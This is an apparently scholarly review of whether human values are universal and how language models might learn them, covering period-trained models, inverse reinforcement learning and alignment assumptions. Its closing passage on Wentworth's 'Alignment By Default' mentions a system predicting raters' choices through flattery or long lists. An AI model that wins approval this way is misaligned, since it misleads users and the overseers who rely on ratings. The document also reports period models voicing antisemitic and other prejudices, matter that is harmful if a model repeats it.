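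A developer could reasonably rely on a model to know that people almost everywhere care about their families. But if a health ministry asks it to draft a leaflet against smoking, the model may appeal to the harm smoke does to others and never mention the body as sacred, which could persuade some readers more. Naming the country in the prompt would not reliably fix this, since Zewail and her colleagues named it every time. The ministry would do better to give the model local survey results or show the draft to people who live there.

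## Models trained only on text from before a set year

Zewail and her colleagues could check a model's estimate of Moroccan morals by surveying Moroccans. Nobody can survey the people of 1900, but they left a great deal of text, and researchers have begun to train language models only on such old text. Researchers can use these period models to test directly whether the values in text stay the same over time. If the universalist account is right, a model trained only on old books should learn the same values as one trained on the web, even if the two differ on particular customs.

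### Asking a modern model to play a past person

Asking a modern model to answer as someone from the past would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well this works. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a model they had trained to date American prose to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century.

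The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much these estimates differ from those for genuine passages, and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example of period prose and 0.35 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a far smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

After further training on period passages, a modern model wrote in a style that the automatic judge couldn't distinguish from genuine period writing, though expert readers often could. Underwood's team showed the readers four answers to the same question, one from a period book and three from models, and asked which was genuine. The readers chose the genuine passage 56% of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30%. Attitudes were especially hard to judge. In an earlier round, the experts had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a passage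 must be to be plausible for 1914, and they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55).

Modern models have since improved a great deal. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The best models now score above 90% on questions of fact, and when GPT-6 Astra writes as if in 1884, the automatic judge usually dates the result to within four years. Writing from a particular social position remains harder. The best score was 71.7, on a scale where genuine answers average 90. The models tend to exaggerate differences between past and present, overusing "thee" and "thou" in dialogue and making women too pious, so measuring piety in their answers would show how modern writers imagine Victorians.

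A modern model's training text also covers events after the period it is asked to portray. A model playing a pacifist in 1913 has been trained on accounts of the First World War, which began the next year, and instructions to forget the war do not reliably remove that information.

### Four sets of period models

A period model has no later knowledge to suppress if all its training text predates the set year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) describe Talkie, the largest period model they know of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM, a smaller English model. Kocur (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) trained three Polish models, and Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) trained one on classical Chinese.

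| Model | Text from | Parameters | Amount of text | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | English books, 97.7% of the text coming from Harvard's library |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 3.1 billion words | Polish periodicals, with some books |
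| Lüshi-1840 | Before 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | Chinese official histories, commentaries on the classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures |

Educated people wrote nearly all of this text. The English models learned mainly from published authors, including scientists, judges and journalists, and the Polish ones from people who wrote for the press. Court historians, scholars and religious writers wrote much of the Chinese text, though the collection also includes popular fiction. TypewriterLM's text includes recorded speech in the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, but these proceedings make up only 0.07% of the total.

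Talkie is particularly useful because Levine and colleagues also trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. The twin does better on most standard tests, partly because many of them include questions about things that nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halves the gap, and the two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Errors in the scanned text probably explain some of the remaining gap. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old texts gave a model only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

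### Later text in the training data

Newer writing often gets into collections of old books through library stamps, prefaces by later editors, or wrong catalogue dates. Levine and colleagues used a program to discard documents containing telltale sequences of words, but Talkie can still name the American president in 1936 and give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, then tested whether their model's knowledge really ended in 1913. They gave it short descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, and measured how surprising it found each one:

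$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

*P* is the probability the model gives to the description, word by word. For example, a description of 50 bytes (about 50 letters and spaces) with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ scores 60/50 = 1.2. A higher score means the model predicted the description less well. TypewriterLM's scores were higher for events after 1913 than for earlier ones, while a modern Llama model's scores changed comparatively little with the date of the event.

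Kocur searched the Polish text for words too recent to belong there, such as "gestapo". "Stalin" was not a reliable sign of later text, because it appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. A later check of the literary texts found translations of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later writing from this source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on period words. Modern Polish models did not show this gap.

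The Chinese books were the hardest to date because the files have no publication year. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. For the second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to date most of the books from their titles and opening words. Liu then deleted passages with late names and dates. A search for other signs still found late text, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic.

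Liu also tested the finished model on histories compiled after 1840. Its surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The rise began in the 1820s, because the official court records in the training text stop at 1820. None of Liu's tests of the model detected the late material already found in its training text. Such tests can show that a model has learned little about a later period but still miss a small amount of later writing in the training text.

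These leaks probably matter little for the study of values, since a few pages about the United Nations are unlikely to change what a model associates with obedience or pleasure. Post-training is a more serious source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues turned Talkie into a conversational model using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then had Claude judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. The historical texts could also distort its values, since etiquette manuals are full of advice to conform. Luo and colleagues were stricter, teaching their model to converse from answers made almost entirely of words in a single old source, although Claude wrote some of the questions.

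### Prejudices and moral verdicts

The developers of these models warn about the values the models express. Kocur reports that the Polish models make antisemitic statements. Liu says that the Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, and Levine and colleagues say that Talkie can be offensive because it reflects the culture of its texts. These warnings don't include measurements of how often such statements occur. They also do little to decide between the two accounts of human nature, because a preference for one's own group is on Brown's list of universals, while who counts as an outsider varies with place and time.

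More systematic evidence comes from two tests of Talkie. *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models, and Talkie was the only one outside the self-expression half of the map. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's verdicts on twelve moral questions with those of GPT-5.5.

The researchers took the questions from old American opinion polls and turned each into a sentence for the model to complete with a judgment and a reason. One was about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband earns enough for the household. They drew 25 answers to each question from each model and chose one to represent it, usually one that gave the model's most common judgment. Talkie called the death penalty for murder and the spanking of children "justifiable". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful",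 on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve questions.

That figure exaggerates how much moral opinion has changed. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested topics and drew four of the questions from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most. They also had to require GPT-5.5 to choose a side, because almost a third of its first answers commented on the question without giving a position. The paper is inconsistent about whether Talkie's verdicts came from the base model or the conversational one, so it is unclear how much Claude may have influenced them.

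Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie's verdict agreed with the majority of Americans polled on five of them. This is weak evidence of agreement, since coin tosses would match the majority on at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. Yakura and colleagues note that the abortion poll asked about a specific case while their sentence was general. Without that question, Talkie matched the majority on five of seven, which coin tosses would equal or beat about 23% of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so even perfect agreement would have been with the views of Americans slightly later than Talkie's training text.

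Universalists would accept the ten disagreements, because all twelve questions concern particular practices, and they expect practices to change. Talkie's reasons may be more informative than its verdicts. Its defense of the death penalty was that murder is too dreadful to punish too severely, and its defense of spanking was that it stops a child from doing worse. A modern reader may reject both conclusions and still recognize the concern for just punishment and for a child's upbringing. But the researchers kept only reasons that people today could understand and had some chance of guessing, so they might have excluded any reason based on a value that has since disappeared.

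### What 240 living people learned from Talkie

Yakura and colleagues collected these verdicts for an experiment on 240 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people now, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The researchers then randomly assigned 121 participants to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, tried to predict its verdicts on four of the questions, chatted again and repeated the ratings.

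Before the conversations, both groups thought that people had valued goodness more a century ago than they do now. Earlier research calls this belief the illusion of moral decline, because repeated surveys show little sign that people's morals have got worse. The average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants who talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Neither group's rating of people today changed significantly, so the perceived decline disappeared in the Talkie group because participants now had a lower opinion of people in the past.

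The experiment therefore shows how a conversation with Talkie changes people's picture of the past. Yakura and colleagues say it does not show what people in 1930 believed. They also note that the Talkie group knew they were talking to a historical model, which may have influenced their ratings.

Many participants also asked Talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, but then rated how much people had valued kindness and honesty. Someone in 1930 could have valued kindness as much as anyone does now but extended it to fewer people. The value would then have stayed the same while the group it covered grew. Similarly, participants in Fessler and colleagues' study condemned the same wrongs everywhere but judged distant ones less harshly.

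### Stand-ins for past populations

In 2024 the behavioural scientist Michael Varnum and three colleagues, including Atari, proposed a more ambitious use for period models. As Yakura and colleagues summarize the proposal, researchers could use the models as simulated participants, whose answers might approximate those of populations that no one can study any more. A psychologist could give a questionnaire to a model trained on texts from Victorian England and treat the results as a rough guide to Victorian psychology. Varnum's team hoped such models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the texts.

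The obvious objection is that only part of the population wrote the texts. If our devout farmer had lived in 1850, he might not have been able to write. If he wrote letters, probably nobody published them. Even if a local printer did, a library may not have kept the pamphlet or scanned it, and the scan may be unreadable. Kocur found that 45% of a sample of passages from the Polish collection were too damaged to correct by hand. At each of these steps, a farmer is more likely to be left out than a bishop.

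A developer's choices can add to the bias. Liu left out 825 books that could not be dated, which removed more books from poorly documented kinds of writing than from others. The Polish collection lacks the best archive of the period's press because the archive's text was not openly available when Kocur gathered the data.

The selective survival of texts would distort estimates of priorities most. If landowners wrote most of what survives, a model may rank property far higher than their tenants did. Estimates of the structure of values could be more reliable, because a landowner and a tenant might both find that ambition conflicts with humility even if they rank the two differently. But the surviving text offers few ways to check this assumption about tenants.

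These models may misrepresent even the people who did write. Underwood and colleagues cite the linguist Thierry Poibeau, who doubts that a model of texts is also a model of the minds behind them. They also warn that compressing many documents into one model may make the writers seem too alike. If so, a single model of Victorian England would understate how much Victorians disagreed, just as current assistants give answers that vary less than those of people in any one nation.

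Varnum's proposal could still work for some groups if researchers checked the results. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a period model further on one person's writings from before a certain date and then comparing its answers with what that person wrote later. The same method could test a model of a community or institution. A model that predicted the later sermons of a group of Methodist ministers would be a reasonable stand-in for the ministers, though not for their congregations.

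### Looking for the value circle in old text

The web contains Schwartz's theory, which has been a problem for every search for his circle inside language models. The Talkie pair could solve this problem because Schwartz published the theory in 1992, more than 60 years after Talkie's training text ends. If the circle is in Talkie, the model must have learned it from ordinary writing.

Abootorabi and colleagues used pairs of texts to find a direction for each value in a modern base model. Researchers could apply the same method to the base versions of Talkie and its twin. They would then compare the arrangement of the directions in each model with Schwartz's circle of values, with circles that place the values in random order, and with the arrangement in the other model.

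The texts would have to mean the same thing in both periods. Yakura and colleagues found that Talkie treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately". With the original sentence, a difference between the models would have looked like a change in moral opinion when it was only a change in English. It would also be better to take the texts from writers of each period than to have a modern model compose them, since it might write them to fit Schwartz's definitions.

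If both models contained the circle, the theory's presence in modern training text could not explain it. The structure would also appear in text from both periods, as universalists and supporters of the intermediate view expect. If only the twin contained it, the result would be harder to interpret. Values might have been organized differently before 1931, the twin might have learned the circle from psychology pages, or bad scanning might have obscured it in Talkie. The two models score similarly on basic language tests, which makes the last explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

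Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest work is *Chronologic*, in which Underwood and colleagues tested both base models on period language by measuring how much probability each gave to genuine passages compared with wrong or anachronistic alternatives. When filling a gap in an old text, Talkie gave the genuine answer more probability than the alternatives 39.5% of the time, and its twin did so 18.2% of the time. On passages written from a particular social position, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. The two models clearly differ in the way their training would suggest, but Talkie's scores are still low.

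Underwood and colleagues also describe an experiment that would come closer to recovering values. A researcher could take advice from a conduct book of 1910 and measure the probability a model assigns to each piece of advice when told that the text is from another decade, another country or a novel. This could show when a rule of behaviour became normal, and whether it became normal in fiction before it did in conduct books. They think no current model is good enough for this.

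The text used to train a period model can span several generations. Talkie learned from Victorian writers as well as those of the 1920s, so its values may be a mixture that no generation held. Comparing models with different cutoff dates would help separate the generations. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, although each later model presumably also includes the earlier models' text.

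The two Talkie models differ in the source of their training text as well as its period. One learned from print, which editors and publishers had selected, and the other from the web, where far more people can publish. If the web-trained model gives more weight to pleasure, people may have come to value pleasure more, or people who always valued it may have gained somewhere to say so. Comparing newspapers from 1925 and 2025 would remove part of the difference in source.

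Even a perfect match between the twins would be weak evidence about humanity as a whole, because modern English writers inherited much of their literature and religion from the writers Talkie learned from. A match between TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 would be much stronger evidence for universal values, because their texts come from traditions that had much less contact with each other and contain little modern psychology. The Chinese model is small, however, and its scriptures include translations from abroad, so the two traditions are not fully independent. Still, if ambition and humility were opposites in both models, a shared psychology textbook could not be the reason.

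## Why one record of behaviour fits many sets of motives

If researchers had everything that people in Victorian England ever wrote, they could predict very well what a Victorian would write next, but they still might not know what any Victorian wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a complete record of what a person does is compatible with every possible set of motives. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

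### Policy, reward and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person using three functions:

- The policy, *π*, gives what she does in every situation she could face. It is the only one that an observer can see.
- The reward, *R*, gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation. It represents her motives.
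- The planner, *p*, turns the reward into the policy. It contains her skill at getting what she wants, along with her habits, biases and mistakes.

The three are related by

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knows *π* has one equation and two unknowns.

Suppose a woman takes cake in 7 of 10 offers. Many researchers would model her with a noisy-choice rule, in which the probability that she takes it is

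$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-bd}}$$

Here the reward, *d*, is how much she wants cake compared with going without, and *b* describes the planner, meaning how reliably she chooses what she wants. A probability of 0.7 requires *bd* = ln(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.85, but does not determine *b* or *d* separately.

| *b* | *d* | What this says about her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She wants cake, and often fails to choose it |
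| 2 | 0.42 | She wants cake half as much, and is twice as reliable |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She longs for cake, but what she wants hardly affects what she does |
| −1 | −0.85 | She dislikes cake, and tends to choose what she dislikes |

All four rows fit equally well. With only ten offers, even the product has a standard error of about 0.7. Another 990 offers would reduce that to about 0.07, but would not help an observer choose between the rows. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the same for people who compare two options, where *b* is their attention. If they choose each option about half the time, the options may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice.

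The difference between the first two rows doesn't affect how her wants compare if *b* is the same for all her choices. Suppose she also accepts tea in 6 of 10 offers, which gives a product of 0.41. She then wants cake about twice as much as tea, whether *b* is 1 or 2. But reliability often varies. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and found that their reliability differed by a factor of six. Two people who take cake equally often may therefore want it to very different degrees.

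Developers face this problem when they train reward models on people's comparisons of answers. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, most judges choose the better answer, but they notice the difference between the second and third answers much more easily than the other differences. The standard method then ranks the second answer above the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that such rewards in post-training are only "partially identified", although they can still produce a useful assistant.

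The last row looks absurd, and Xing excludes it by requiring *b* to be zero or more. That assumption is sensible, but it does not come from the data. Exactly opposite motives can also produce the same action in someone who chooses perfectly well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob bets very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

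### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalizes the example. For every policy *π* and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces *π*. This planner has the woman take cake seven times in ten whether she loves it, hates it or wants to rule the world. So if an AI system tried to serve her without assuming anything about her planner, then whatever it did, it could not rule out a reward under which its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss.

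The obvious objection is that a planner that ignores every desire is contrived, and that scientists prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
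2. She is perfectly rational, and at every moment wants exactly the action she takes.
3. She is perfectly irrational, hates every action she takes, and always chooses what she hates most.

Each explanation needs a program for her policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward produces her policy, so a program for the planner and reward needs only a little more code to become a program for the policy.

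A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would need many details like this.

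Excluding the three absurd explanations by hand would not be enough. For any sensible pair of planner and reward, define a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The reversed pair fits the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. The last row of the cake table is an example of a reversed pair.

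Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd and reversed pairs, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". Such assumptions are often easy to find. For example, it is fairly safe to assume that people who ask for directions want to reach their destination. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the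 quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Writing is behaviour too

The theorem applies to writing because writing is behaviour. A guest who writes to her host that the cake was wonderful may have loved it and been honest, or disliked it and been polite. Her letter is part of her policy, whether she liked the cake is part of her reward, and her politeness can be part of her planner.

The audience can have a similar effect. The devout farmer may tell his priest that he kept the holy day gladly because it is true, or because the priest decides who rents the church's field. He may also deceive himself. If he mainly wanted his neighbours' approval, he could still sincerely write that he acted from faith, as Brown's fasters probably would.

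Pretraining only improves a model's prediction of the next word, so it does not settle which of two explanations of the guest's letter is true if both predict the same words. The model may not need an explanation, because it can learn that thank-you letters praise the food without representing whether the guests enjoyed it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person leaves the same archive but would prefer different actions. For example, she might want her letters published after her death in one world and burned in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive must give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More documents of the same kind would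 not change this, but a reliable statement of her wishes, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds would.

### When people explain themselves

Text is a much better source than a record of cake offers because it also contains people's explanations of what they do. Diarists regret their decisions, defendants say they acted by accident, and advice columnists tell readers they are fooling themselves. If Alice were a character in a novel, the narrator might say directly that she was in love with Bob. These explanations give information about planners as well as rewards. Someone who writes "I ate the cake and hated myself for it" reports both a desire and a judgment that acting on it was a mistake.

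Training texts may also contain the assumptions that the theorem requires. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and errors, and often agree. They infer that people must share normative assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. If people express those assumptions when they write about one another, a language model could learn them from text without anyone having to write them out as rules.

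This reply resolves much of the problem. If the woman writes that she loves cake but is trying to eat less of it, and we believe her, we can discard the last row of the table. A general assumption that people usually mean what they say about themselves replaces many separate assumptions about particular biases. It does not give exact values of *b* and *d*, but developers rarely need them.

However, the assumption that people mean what they say can't come from the text. An explanation is another piece of behaviour, so we can add it to the record and apply the theorem again. The reversed woman now dislikes cake, tends to take it, and tends to write that she loves it. Nobody would take this interpretation seriously, but people often do say things they don't mean, as when a guest politely praises a bad meal or a guilty defendant pleads not guilty, and a reader has to decide when to believe them.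 Other documents help only if the reader has some reason to trust them more. For example, a friend's letter might contradict the defendant's plea, but the friend might hold a grudge.

There are good reasons to doubt some of the explanations people give for their own behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that changing the order of questions can change what people say about their values. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Motives scored from stories also correlate only weakly with the motives people report.

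Explanations of behaviour also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. Miller attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person rather than to differences in thinking, experience or information. A single study provides little evidence of how large such differences are across the world, but it shows that a developer cannot assume they are absent.

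Suppose a man fails to repay a loan. Writers in one society might usually call him greedy, while writers in another might usually say that his brothers needed the money. A model trained mainly on text from the first society could predict exactly what debtors do in the second and still explain it wrongly. More records of unpaid loans would not correct the error. Atari and colleagues found that GPT tends to complete "I am…" with personal characteristics, which suggests that a model trained largely on English text may default to a conception of the person that many of its users do not share.

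Text can therefore show how a community explains its members' conduct, but those explanations could be false even if all societies agreed on them. For instance, people everywhere might explain their own generosity as kindness when they partly want a good reputation.

### What changed circumstances can reveal

Later researchers have mostly assumed that they know the planner, and asked how much this tells them about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study someone who follows a noisy-choice rule and cares about the future. They prove that the following reward explains her behaviour perfectly for any choice of the function *v*:

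$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here *f* is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *π* is the probability that she takes that action. *T* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and *v* is how good it is overall to be in a situation. The constant *λ* measures how noisy her choices are, and the constant *γ* measures how much she cares about the future. Because *v* can take any value in each situation, we cannot tell from her choices whether she wants an action for itself or for what it leads to.

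Suppose that taking the cake pleases the host. If *b* is 1, the pleasure of eating the cake and the later benefit of having pleased the host add up to 0.85, but any split between the two is possible. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different degrees of concern for the future, determines the reward except for a constant. For example, if the woman takes cake in 6 of 10 cases when nobody else is there, eating it contributes 0.41 and pleasing the host contributes the other 0.44.

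This works only if she wants the same things in company as alone. It also depends on the assumed planner. If *b* is −1, the same observations give −0.41 and −0.44, which describe a woman who dislikes cake, wants to displease her host, and tends to act against both preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing someone in more situations does not necessarily remove this kind of ambiguity.

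*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data and a known planner.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best action in every situation | How much better it is than the others, and much else about the reward |
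| How often a noisy chooser takes each action | Whether she wants the action itself or its later results |
| Noisy comparisons of short sequences of events | Only the rewards of events that cannot happen |
| Perfectly accurate comparisons of the same sequences | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfectly consistent ones. If someone always chooses cake over bread, we learn only that she prefers cake. If she chooses cake 70% of the time, we can also infer how strong her preference is, provided we know exactly how randomness affects her choices. People who are still learning what they like are harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that, without stronger assumptions, an observer can infer only such a person's preferred action in each situation.

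Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources narrows the possible motives when each rules out some that the other leaves open. A farmer's letters and account book might work this way, since he wrote about what he valued in one and recorded what he paid for in the other. But within a single environment, most of the sources the researchers studied leave similar possibilities open, so they expect evidence from several environments to help more. Response times could also help, though a finished letter does not show how long its writer hesitated. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most.

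A reward that fits behaviour in one environment perfectly may be useless in another. Skalse and colleagues show that if actions have different consequences in the new environment, the inferred reward for those actions can be almost anything. Their proof covers rewards that depend on the situation that follows an action, and simpler kinds of reward avoid this particular problem. Still, motives inferred from Victorian letters might explain Victorian conduct perfectly but be little help in predicting what the writers would do with modern contraception or bank accounts.

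All these results assume that the observer has the right planner, which nobody does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and related fields. They therefore ask which errors in the planner still let an observer infer roughly the right reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that an observer using the noisy-choice model can be wrong by any amount about how noisy the person is, and the inferred reward is still guaranteed to be close to the true one. But for wide classes of models, even a tiny error about how much she values the future, or about the consequences of her actions, removes that guarantee.

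The result about consequences matters when reading texts from unfamiliar societies. If refusing cake insults the host, a reader who does not know this will overestimate how much a guest who eats it likes cake. Particularists have long said that outsiders misread conduct when they do not know what it means locally, and the result is a mathematical version of part of that claim.

### What each account would assume

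Universalists would assume that the reward comes from motivational mechanisms that evolution gave to all people. An observer could then start with a short list of likely motives, such as food, the welfare of one's children and the approval of one's group. It would be very unlikely, for example, that a woman who seeks out food hates it. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating what evolution selected for as what people want. A couple who use contraception will have fewer descendants, but that doesn't mean they are mistaken about what they want. The list also leaves many explanations open, because someone can take cake out of hunger, affection for the host or a desire for status.

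Supporters of the intermediate view would assume that everyone has the same motives in different strengths. Economists similarly assume that a reward has a known form with only a few unknown numbers. With Schwartz's ten values, for example, the observer would have to estimate ten weights for each society or person, which is far easier than choosing among all possible rewards. But a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. Rawat and Rust describe a common method in which researchers assume they know the reward of one option, such as zero for giving up on a serialized novel. If they are wrong, their model can still fit all the observed behaviour and then make false predictions when circumstances change. Similarly, ten weights might fit a society's behaviour well even if some of its members were moved by something not on Schwartz's list.

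Particularists would take the assumptions from the society itself, using its members' explanations to decide what counts as a motive and what counts as a mistake. A developer would then need text by members of every society the model is supposed to understand. This avoids imposing one culture's explanations on another, but it gives no independent way to challenge an explanation that the whole society finds flattering. It also makes motives hard to compare across societies, since "greed" in one and "duty to brothers" in another might describe the same motive.

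*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) extends the social view by treating preferences as products of social life and rationality itself as a norm that people learn. It argues that methods based on revealed preferences assume fixed preferences, and so fail when someone's taste changes from rock music to electronic music. An economist could answer that the reward may depend on a person's age or past experience. The methods could then account for the change, but with more unknowns, and an observer could no longer assume that two situations reveal the same reward.

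Researchers cannot choose among the three accounts by how well they fit the record, because each can fit it with its own assumptions about planners and rewards. To compare them, researchers need predictions about something outside the record, such as what people will do when a familiar custom no longer has its usual consequences. A developer who asks a model about motives should therefore note which assumptions the answer depends on and whose explanations they came from.

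## Proposals to take an AI system's values from text or from human nature

Any method of learning what people want depends on assumptions about people, but few developers state theirs. Smart and colleagues reviewed alignment research to identify these assumptions. They started with four influential papers on training models to follow human preferences, collected 576 later papers that cited them, and kept the 94 that focused on values. At least two of the researchers scored each paper on a list of questions.

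| Assumption | Share of papers | Readers' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can measure values | 90% | 0.54 |
| A system should maximize some numerical reward or utility | 87% | 0.37 |
| Preferences can stand in for values | 82% | 0.47 |
| A description of values can leave out their social context | 66% | 0.24 |
| Values do not change | 53% | 0.13 |

The last two figures are very rough because the readers agreed on those questions only about half the time. The high figures for preferences and utility partly reflect the choice of starting papers. A search that began with work on machine ethics would probably have found other assumptions.

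Projects in this literature typically collect choices from many raters and fit one reward to all of them. If six raters in ten put honesty before kindness and the other four put kindness first, the reward will tend to favour honesty for everyone. Universalism doesn't require everyone to rank values in the same order, so the usual method assumes more agreement than universalism does, whether or not the developers who use it believe that agreement exists.

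### A concept of human values inside the predictor

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth asks whether ordinary training could produce a system that pursues human values, even if nobody works out how to specify them. He puts the chance at about 10%.

He begins by imagining a simulation of every molecule in a village. It would predict everything the villagers did, so their values would be in it somewhere, but nobody could point to the part that represented them. A developer who wanted a system to pursue those values would have no part of the simulation to use as its goal. Similarly, a simulated forest contains trees but does not mark which molecules belong to them. Many neural networks that learned only to predict, however, do represent trees simply, for example with a single neuron or one direction in their activations.

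Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of everything about an object that matters to things far away. The position of each molecule in the bark makes no difference to someone across the field, because random air movements drown out its effects. But if that person knows the object is a tree, they can infer a good deal about it and about other trees. No real system can track every molecule, so any system that predicts well will need such summaries, and different systems should arrive at similar ones.

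He expects this to hold for values too. You can learn a lot about people far away by knowing one human being, so "human" is a natural abstraction. He thinks humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, and he gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will contain a simple representation of human values.

The next stage is training on data about what people want, which are always an imperfect proxy for their values. For example, raters might compare pairs of answers. A system could predict their choices by judging which answer is better for the user, or by judging which would appeal to a rater in a hurry, such as one with flattery or a long list. If the system already contains a simple representation of what people value, the first method is easier to learn. Training could then use that representation, and the system would pursue the values instead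 of the ratings.

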